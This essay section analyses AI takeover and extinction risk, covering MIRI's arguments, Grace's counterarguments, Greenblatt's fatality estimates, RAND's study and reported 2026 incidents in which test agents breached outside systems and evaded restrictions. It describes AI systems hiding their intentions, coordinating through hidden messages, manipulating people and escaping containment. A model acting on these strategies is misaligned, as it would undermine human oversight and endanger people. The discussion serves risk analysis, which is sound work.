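MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and intentions until people can no longer stop it. It could prepare several plans at once, and only one would have to work. Having many plans helps a system much more if it can also hide its failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If failures never attract attention, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of producing at least one success. If half of all failures instead lead people to shut the system down for good, each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 40% chance of ending in shutdown and a 40% chance of leaving the system free to try again. Its chance of ever succeeding is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, even with unlimited attempts. If only 5% of failures lead to shutdown,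 that chance is 83%.

People, however, might get only one chance. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test an AI only before it can kill everyone, but need it to be safe afterwards. They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour would prove little.

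Much of that argument is about whether developers can give a superintelligence the right goals. If we assume it is misaligned, the argument still applies to monitoring, containment and off switches, which people would have tested only on weaker systems. If AI improves gradually, each generation might serve as a test for the next. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that gradual progress still leads to a point where takeover becomes a realistic option, and safeguards must then work under untested conditions.

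A superintelligence would have a similar problem, since it couldn't rehearse conquering the world. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand their subject well, as with space probes. They think a superintelligence would have that understanding and its overseers wouldn't. It is easier to believe that a superintelligence would understand computers and machinery that well than that it would understand how eight billion people and their governments would react.

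### Intelligence and power

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system's power to change the world depends partly on the access and authority people give it. People could therefore limit its power without limiting its intelligence.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also doubts that individual intelligence explains human dominance. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let millions of people cooperate. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. More intelligent people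 don't seem to dominate today either. Grace cites an estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

This is a good argument against expecting one slightly superhuman system to conquer the world. Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable person, whereas dangerous superintelligence is far more capable. She also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and she accepts that a large enough group of them might take over. They probably could if their combined ability matched that of a million human civilisations, but probably not if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's.

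MIRI's imagined nation would be somewhere in between. Suppose it had 1,000 members, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a person. They would do 10 million person-years of thinking each year. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years, the nation could match that amount of work in about 11 days. But many of the project's workers built and ran industrial plants, and thinking can't replace that work.

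Grace also asks how an AI system would gain resources. It might have no property, vote or legal rights, and its owner would keep the money it earned. A superintelligence could try theft or deception, or it could wait for people to give it power because it was useful. Bales and colleagues mention militaries that might hand over control of their drones. Grace sees a constant risk that AI systems would persuade people to give them power.

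Grace argues that a misaligned system should be compared with people using the best AI tools, not with people working alone. She adds that employers would often prefer the tools, because they couldn't be sure of an autonomous system's goals. A commenter on her essay replies that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems should beat a person paired with one, and the person would slow the work down. Grace thinks this delay matters most in quick tasks and least in large projects, where a few minutes spent consulting a tool make little difference. If that's right, people with tools would compete better at designing a defence over several months than at fighting off a cyberattack in real time.

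The benefits of extra intelligence may also be limited. Nobody can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses, and chaotic systems like the weather remain hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Grace suspects that most important tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement, but she doesn't think anyone has shown how much.

The arguments so far concern whether a takeover attempt would succeed, but Grace also questions whether most AI systems would make one. She gives the example that she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would help a little, but the effort required makes it an absurd plan. An AI that wanted to raise Amazon's market share might likewise find selling things easier than conquering the world. If it cared only about the next few months, it would have even less reason to plan a conquest.

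MIRI replies that people could interfere with almost any goal by switching the system off, changing its objectives or building a rival. An AI could want to remove those threats even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. It has a reason to attempt a takeover only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort and the risk of failure, which Grace calls an empirical question. We should expect most misaligned superintelligences to try if a takeover would take little effort, but some to settle for less if it would take a lot.

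### Physical limits and human labour

MIRI accepts that thinking 10,000 times faster doesn't mean inventing things 10,000 times faster. A car that is a hundred times faster won't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter, because the driver still has to sit in traffic and walk around the shop.

For example, suppose a project takes people ten years, five of them spent thinking and five spent building things and waiting for experiments. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of 10,000 still leaves about five years of physical work. To finish much sooner, the system would have to reduce the physical work as well. If better planning eliminated 90% of it, the project would take about six months.

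MIRI argues that a superintelligence could replace many physical tests with careful planning. Google's programmers test several designs a day because tests are cheap, while the designers of space probes rely on simulations and planning because theirs are expensive. Every test would seem slow to a fast thinker, so it would plan as the probe designers do. MIRI also expects it to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments faster than human-scale equipment. How much planning can replace physical work probably varies by field. Grace suggests that in medicine, for example, faster thinking alone might not help much.

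Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, put more weight on AI's dependence on people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and lay cables. They think a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity, at least until machines could do all of that work. They describe the steps towards full automation as "checkpoints" where people could notice the danger and intervene. Other checkpoints would be giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction and each expansion of the data centres it runs on.

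This dependence is a better argument against early extinction than against takeover, because an AI that needed workers could take control and keep them working. Dependence also gives people bargaining power, since they could stop supplying electricity or spare parts. But they would have to realise what was happening and act together while they could still bear the economic losses from stopping. MIRI expects those losses to grow as the economy relies more on AI.

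A checkpoint also protects people only if someone is willing to stop there. Companies have commercial reasons to automate factories, and governments have military reasons to automate weapons. Both might fail to see a robot factory as part of a takeover, especially if the AI appeared loyal. Richards and colleagues recognise that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That might work well against today's scams, but it is hard to know how well it would work against a system much better at persuasion than any person.

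They also expect robotics to develop more slowly than software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, disagrees. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. He compares converting car factories to the wartime switch from civilian to military goods. At first, AI might direct unskilled human workers. Factory owners and governments would still have to cooperate, although they might do so willingly if robots were profitable.

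The longer this period lasts, the more time people have to discover what the system is doing. If people had a 20% chance each year of discovering a hidden plan and stopping it, they would stop 67% of such plans within five years but only 11% within six months. The 20% is invented and might fall as the system improved. But even with the same yearly chance, a forecaster who expects a robot economy to take years should give a lower probability of takeover than one who expects it to take months.

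### Rival systems and better defences

If several companies built superintelligences at about the same time, a misaligned one would have to defeat its rivals or win them over. Yudkowsky and Soares think it wildly implausible that superintelligences would police one another. Such policing would have to work the first time, and nobody knows how to make any of the systems care about people.

Rival AI systems could oppose a system that threatened their goals even if they didn't care about people. But they might prefer to divide the world among themselves, which would still be an AI takeover. People would have some advantage in bargaining with them, because human courts and contracts can make promises credible, while systems that planned to overthrow those institutions couldn't rely on them to enforce a deal with each other. But AI systems might also coordinate without people noticing. The Argument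 describes one system sending another a hidden message about its favourite animal in what looked like an ordinary sequence of numbers.

Rival AIs add little safety if they share flaws. Suppose there are five, each with a 40% chance of opposing a takeover, and that one opponent is enough to stop it. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one opposes it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the same training has given all five the same goals, they might all make the same choice, in which case the chance is only 40%. Aligned rivals would help most. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems caused by rapid progress, but that other problems would arrive before the superintelligence did.

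Human defences may improve as well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them:

**G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)**

Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so comparing them helps organise the question but can't be used for calculation. A widening gap doesn't by itself mean people have lost control, because their safeguards may have started with a wide margin. Grace imagines attackers and defenders each improving over several rounds and then settling into a new balance, like superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers.

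Defenders need time for this, and how much they have depends on how fast AI's output grows. Grace points out that feedback loops can be slow, since technology has helped people build better technology for centuries. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's cognitive work and people's contribution stays constant. AI's output must grow 99-fold to match theirs, which takes between six and seven doublings. People would have more than six years to learn how to control it if its output doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion would require decisions much faster than human institutions can normally make them.

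*AI as Normal Technology* expects that people can manage AI like earlier technologies, partly because its effects are gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first. It also argues against slowing the development of defences, so people can disagree about whether AI is a normal technology and still agree that defences should improve.

### Would people respond to a warning?

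Even poor defences might improve if weaker AI systems caused frightening but recoverable accidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that the arguments for a halt are already strong, but that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms so far are much smaller than the predicted ones. A warning shot of this kind could persuade them.

An AI system might give people clear evidence of the danger by attempting a takeover too early and failing. The non-review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book acknowledges that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected a more powerful system to replace it. Even after such a failure, people would have no experience of a system with a 95% chance of success.

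Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out useful warnings, but in *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the online supplement, they give several reasons not to rely on them. Danger may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, for example. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

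They also doubt that developers understand their systems well enough to learn from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe had probably started it, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI behaves badly, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding out what caused it.

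Their other historical example is Covid-19. Some experts had warned for years that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and researchers still dispute whether one caused Covid. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility should have been enough to end the riskiest virus research, but as of August 2025 that research continued with few restrictions. The comparison is imperfect because people disagreed about Covid's cause, while the cause of a takeover attempt might be harder to dispute if there were records of the AI's actions. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a counterexample to their pessimism. After the September 11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a modest AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready to propose one.

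A successful ban would lower the chance that dangerous superintelligence arrives, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the chance of takeover if it did arrive. It might even make that chance higher than a simple average across possible futures suggests. Suppose there are 100 possible futures in which people are on course to build a misaligned superintelligence. In 50, they take warnings seriously, cancelling the project in 40 and building the system with good preparation in the other ten, where takeover has a 20% chance. In the remaining 50, they ignore the warnings and build the system, and takeover has an 80% chance. Dangerous superintelligence therefore arrives in 60 futures, and takeover follows in 2 + 40, or 42. The chance of takeover given dangerous superintelligence is 70%, higher than the 50% average of the two risks, because people who take warnings seriously usually cancel the project.

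### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a limited test. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

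Both companies then paused or delayed some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says it halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

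Someone who expects correction to work can point out that people discovered the intrusions, published investigations and accepted costly delays before anything worse happened. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug", which no longer fits. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a small example of the change. He started writing before he had read about the Hugging Face incident in detail. While he was too busy to finish, extinction risk became such a prominent topic that he decided to start again.

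Someone who expects correction to fail can point to the delays. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay was tolerable with these agents, but at the speed MIRI imagines, it would give a superintelligence nearly 200 years of thinking. Anthropic disclosed its breaches months after the earliest one. The first round of corrections also didn't prevent another escape from restrictions in September, although OpenAI responded to that one more forcefully.

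The agents in these incidents were far weaker than a superintelligence, and nobody can count the incidents that went undetected. The companies also paused voluntarily. As MIRI argues, a cautious developer that stops work doesn't prevent a less cautious one from continuing.

This is why both sides can read the same events as support for their view. If someone starts out 50% confident that correction will eventually work, they might expect a detected incident and a pause in 80% of worlds where it does and 50% of worlds where it doesn't. Seeing both should then raise their confidence to about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3). These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks weak systems would get caught in either kind of world should update only modestly. A more informative test would be whether developers can quickly detect a capable system that is trying to hide, and whether competitors also pause when one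 developer does.

### What would justify a high, middle or low estimate

Most of the disagreement comes down to four variables.

| Variable | Takeover more likely | Takeover less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | AI goes from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months | Progress takes years, with time to test defences |
| Comparable systems | One system has a large lead, or its rivals share its goals | Several independent systems, some of them aligned |
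| Dependence on human labour | Robots soon replace workers, or people keep supplying the AI unknowingly | AI needs people for years, and they can withhold what it needs |
| Society's response | People detect the danger slowly, and competitors keep going | People detect it early and stop every dangerous project |

A high estimate, say above 80%, requires confidence that a misaligned superintelligence would try to take over and succeed. A very fast takeoff could justify that confidence by leaving little time for rivals or defences to develop. So could a slower one, if the system could reliably hide its goals while people willingly gave it factories, money and military control. Greater intelligence than people's isn't enough on its own.

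A middle estimate often reflects uncertainty about which situation we would face. Someone might give takeover a 90% chance after a fast takeoff and a 30% chance after a slow one. If they thought the two equally likely, their overall estimate would be 60%, even though they wouldn't put the chance near 60% in either case. New evidence about the speed of AI progress could move their estimate much closer to 90% or 30%.

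A low estimate, say below 20%, needs reasons that would still hold against a superintelligence. Such reasons could be that aligned systems of similar ability would be watching, that people would control essential supplies for years and be ready to cut them off, or that most misaligned systems would have goals too modest to justify the risk. For example, if only 30% would attempt a takeover and half of those would succeed, the chance of takeover would be 15%. The weakness of today's agents and the failure of very clever people to rule the world are not good reasons for a low estimate, because neither would hold against a superintelligence.

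## Estimating the step from takeover to extinction or permanent loss

An AI that had taken over the world could kill everyone, but it could also leave people alive under its rule. A forecast of extinction counts only the first outcome, while a forecast of existential catastrophe usually counts much of the second as well. With X for extinction, and every extinction counting as existential:

**P(E given T) = P(X given T) + P(not X given T) × P(permanent loss given T and not X)**

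"Permanent loss" means that people survive the takeover but humanity loses its long-term potential for good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 30% chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, an 80% chance of causing permanent loss. The chance of existential catastrophe is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. Lowering the chance of extinction to 10% would reduce the total only to 82%. Someone can therefore be very unsure whether a takeover would kill everyone and still be confident that it would be an existential catastrophe.

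### Why an AI in control might kill everyone

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. It might boil the oceans, or take apart the biosphere or Earth itself for energy and materials. Soares made a similar argument to CNN, in the report on Scripps News. He expects AI systems to make the world uninhabitable for people if they have any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to maintain a human habitat.

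An AI might also kill people because, even after defeat, they might sabotage power stations or build a second superintelligence with different goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind.

Many people could die in the takeover itself. A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival systems, and that killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plan more reliable. Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill more people, and adds that failed attempts could kill many too. But he thinks an AI could often do better by building up power gradually, because mass killing would provoke a stronger response and drive away human allies. He points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people.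 Other commenters reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI with enough robots wouldn't need.

How much each of these reasons matters depends on how powerful the AI is. Survivors would pose the greatest threat to an AI that had barely won, but it might still need human workers. They would pose little threat to an AI far beyond human reach, but its industry could grow large enough to destroy the environment. More capable AI could therefore be less likely to kill people on purpose and more likely to kill them as a side effect.

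Greenblatt also considers an AI that wants to do something to people that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a misaligned system might develop odd preferences about them, such as wanting to rewire everyone's brain so that they approve of it. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on what it wanted would probably settle on goals less specific than the state of the people now alive.

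### Why it might spare them

A superintelligence would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. An AI that could spread through space would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to stop it from killing them as a side effect of industrial expansion. That preference would probably not stop it from killing people to win a war, because sparing them could make it lose.

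People might survive but lose the world they know. Preserving Earth's environment takes more resources than keeping people alive, so an AI that cares only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and house them in shelters. It could use even less by scanning their brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take about a trillionth of its resources.

An AI's concern for people could come from training. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, Christiano has argued that AI could plausibly be somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. The comparison is not very comforting, since people have driven some species extinct while protecting others.

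An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them as part of a trade. It might keep them alive in case it later meets an alien civilisation that would reward it for doing so. It might also take part in *acausal trade*, where two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, it might spare humans because it predicts that some distant civilisation rewards AIs that do. Or it might spare them because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose creators are watching how it treats people.

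These possibilities are very speculative. A commenter on Redwood Research's post gives them and the AI's own preferences a combined chance of no more than 10–15%. The commenter points out that aliens would have to care about humans in particular to help humanity, because if they only wanted more happy beings, they could create trillions of them elsewhere. Another commenter suggests that some bidders might prefer keeping a frozen human specimen or a well-run human zoo to preserving a free civilisation.

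Greenblatt recognises three ways in which people could die even if an AI slightly preferred to keep them alive. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered. Several AIs might be competing too fiercely for any of them to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to keeping people alive, just as companies and governments seldom do small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work.

### Greenblatt's estimates

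Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction and the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. The death toll is an average over futures in which everyone, some people or hardly anyone dies. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he shows how he reached the figures.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that the motive will be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for AIs that care much more about people and AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

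He adds smaller risks from AIs that want to harm people and from the takeover itself:

| Cause, given a takeover | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| AI wants to kill or drastically alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

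In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people who die across all cases is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

His definitions affect these figures. He counts a person as dead if the AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, but not if it uploads them and they would accept this on reflection. Counting every upload as a death would raise the expected number of deaths, while counting only bodily death would lower the number expected from forced alterations. He also counts only extinctions that happen within 300 years of the takeover.

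Greenblatt became somewhat gloomier after further reflection. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gives a 35% chance that AIs will care enough about people, for their own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. If the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he gives a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive to keep people alive. He raises the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He also gives a 25% chance of effective extinction, but doesn't say whether this covers every cause or only industrial expansion, for which his earlier estimate was 15%.

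MIRI's research leaders are much more pessimistic. If they expect extinction to follow a takeover, their forecast of more than 90% implies that the chance of extinction given takeover is also above 90%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt and puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%.

### Would slight concern be enough?

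Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, against relying on AIs to care slightly about people. They deny that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time must be 95% nice and so will give people a decent share of the future. They argue that an AI could have many humanlike drives and still lack the one that matters. For example, a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever.

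They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agonising deaths. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first change people to suit its other preferences.

Even an AI that wanted only "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They conclude that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, and that rushed development is unlikely to produce such an AI.

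This argues more strongly against a good future than against survival. In several of their examples, people live on in an unpleasant or stunted form. If an AI imposed 2020s values on humanity forever, a forecaster should count that as an existential catastrophe but not as an extinction. The examples of editing are harder to classify, because Greenblatt would count a drastic enough edit as death. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons to expect extinction, including their belief that an AI probably won't develop even a slight concern of this kind.

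A commenter on Greenblatt's post questions whether slight concern for humans would lead an AI to use any resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples. A billionth of the universe's resources could be a whole galaxy, and an AI might have a better use for a galaxy than saving Earth.

Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that will actually give up a small share of its resources for humans, however much it acquires. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since most people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. His critics suspect that this concern is peculiar to humans and that training won't reproduce it.

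The answer can reverse an AI's decision, even if the AI cares a little about people in either case. Suppose that sparing humanity means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. An AI that sets aside a millionth of its resources for people has a thousand galaxies to use for them, so it can give up one. An AI that values humanity's survival at a thousandth of a galaxy will refuse.

Nobody knows which kind of concern for people, if any, a misaligned superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that most imaginable goals leave no place for people, but as another commenter points out, developers don't choose goals at random. They train AI on human writing and try to make it helpful. That makes some concern for people more likely than a random choice would, but the concern might not survive in a system that had already turned against its makers.

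### Why killing everyone is hard

An AI that tried to kill everyone might fail. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes a study of this question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They studied whether AI could succeed in killing everyone and didn't estimate whether it would try.

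The team examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. It concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be catastrophic, but people are too numerous and widely dispersed for all of them to die.

The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to killing everyone would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, including the poles. Producing greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would need to do this on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

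Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The team found that an AI would need all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to go on killing after society had started to collapse.

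He concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it. Developers might even unintentionally create a system that met all four conditions.

Using RAND's result as an estimate of extinction given takeover would be a mistake, because RAND imagined an AI that still had to gain control of weapons and factories and deceive the people around it. An AI that had already taken over would have that control and much less need for secrecy. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the four conditions has a 30% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is less than 1%. If a takeover guarantees the second and third, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

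The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues that an AI could gain control with few deaths and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. The bombing was only part of an invasion, so 1,150 understates the violence the Germans used. The occupation ended after five years because other countries fought Germany, but an AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies.

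The Observatory also objects that RAND studied only three methods. A superintelligence might use one that nobody has considered. Greenblatt's main route to extinction, uncontrolled industrial growth, isn't among the three, and it doesn't fit RAND's first condition because an AI could cause extinction this way without aiming to.

Other experts stress obstacles that an AI would meet before a takeover. In the CNN report on Scripps News, Khlaaf says that nuclear facilities keep their control systems off the public internet. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, says that designing a working pathogen is far harder than producing a list of parts. He adds that laws and police already control the supplies needed for chemical weapons well. These barriers are good reasons to lower the estimated chance of takeover, but weaker reasons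 to lower the estimated chance of extinction after one, because they depend on people guarding the facilities and enforcing the laws.

Soares thinks such details miss the point, because he fears an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop weapons more advanced than ours. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments act on them. His complaint applies to confident forecasts in both directions. If we can't tell what a superintelligence could build, we have no good grounds for putting the probability of extinction given takeover at 99% or at 1%.

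### Recovery from a disaster

A disaster could kill nearly everyone without causing extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors.

Even a large group of survivors would have to find food, avoid the original danger and raise children in the ruins. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that recovery doesn't require today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable future. By that standard, a civilisation that took 5,000 years to recover would have suffered a terrible disaster but not an existential one.

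If an AI stops working in the disaster it causes, perhaps because nobody is left to run its power stations, conditions might later improve for survivors, as after a nuclear war. But an AI that can maintain itself could search for the remaining communities, learn from its failures and stop anyone who tried to rebuild.

Suppose that 100 isolated communities survive the first disaster. If no enemy remains, some of them may grow and resettle the planet. Now suppose instead that a hostile AI has a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying each community, independently of the others, and that the survivors start no new settlements. The chance that at least one community is left after a century is about 45%. After two centuries it is below 0.4%.

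A persistent AI could also make the loss permanent without hunting down survivors. It might ignore small groups but destroy any large city or advanced laboratory. People could then live for thousands of years with no prospect of regaining control. If the AI never stopped, this would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct.

The 2022 tournament's medians imply that 18–25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. That share may therefore be too low for catastrophes that follow a takeover, since it also covers disasters after which no hostile system would remain. The estimate also depends on the time limit. The Existential Risk Observatory's author says in a comment that an AI in secure control could wait billions of years before acting. Greenblatt stops counting after 300 years, and most forecasts stop at 2100, when a slow extinction might have barely begun.

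### If people survive, is it still an existential catastrophe?

Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, even though everybody might survive it. He uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which concerns humanity's long-term potential. His estimate assumes that the disempowerment is permanent, so people would never again choose their own future, and its value would depend on what the AI systems in charge did with it. Those systems would have goals that their makers didn't intend, so he thinks a valuable future is unlikely.

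One objection is that survivors of a takeover might live well. A superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and leave people free in their private lives. Many people today have almost no influence over the world's future and still live good lives. Someone who judges the outcome by how well the survivors live might not call it a catastrophe.

The usual answer is that humanity could have had far more. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that losing all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if some happy people lived on in a "terrarium". This argument is convincing if the future's value is proportional to the number of good lives in it, because a comfortable Earth would then have almost none of the value of a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies. It is less convincing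 to someone who thinks a few billion people living well for a very long time would achieve most of what matters.

Greenblatt rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he says that survivors would still have lost power and that the future would probably be much worse. He adds that whether extinction given takeover is 10% or 90% likely shouldn't much change what people do now. That makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, but the difference would matter far more to someone who cares mainly about whether people alive today survive.

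A second objection is that people might regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence, such as institutions that can revise decisions or the option of replacing the AI systems. If "takeover" already means that humans can't take control back, a forecaster who expects a successful rebellion should lower the chance of takeover. Also lowering the chance that a takeover is existential would count the same possibility twice. That definition still allows for an AI that hands control back voluntarily, perhaps because its goals change.

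The third objection is that AI successors might have lives of value. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two prominent examples of this view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. According to The New York Times, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

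Yudkowsky and Soares agree that minds can matter even if they run on computer chips and have values very different from ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But they think killing everyone to make room for it would be monstrous, and they don't expect a rushed superintelligence to create a future worth having. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to create other flourishing minds. It could also use up the resources that more generous civilisations would need. Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows with nobody there to watch them.

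Much of this dispute is about facts. Sutton and Soares could agree that a universe full of happy AI minds would be valuable and still disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence would create one. The rest is about ethics, which no forecasting record can settle. Some people would regard humanity's death as a catastrophe however well its successors lived, while others would regard it as a terrible crime that still led to a good future.

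### A worked example

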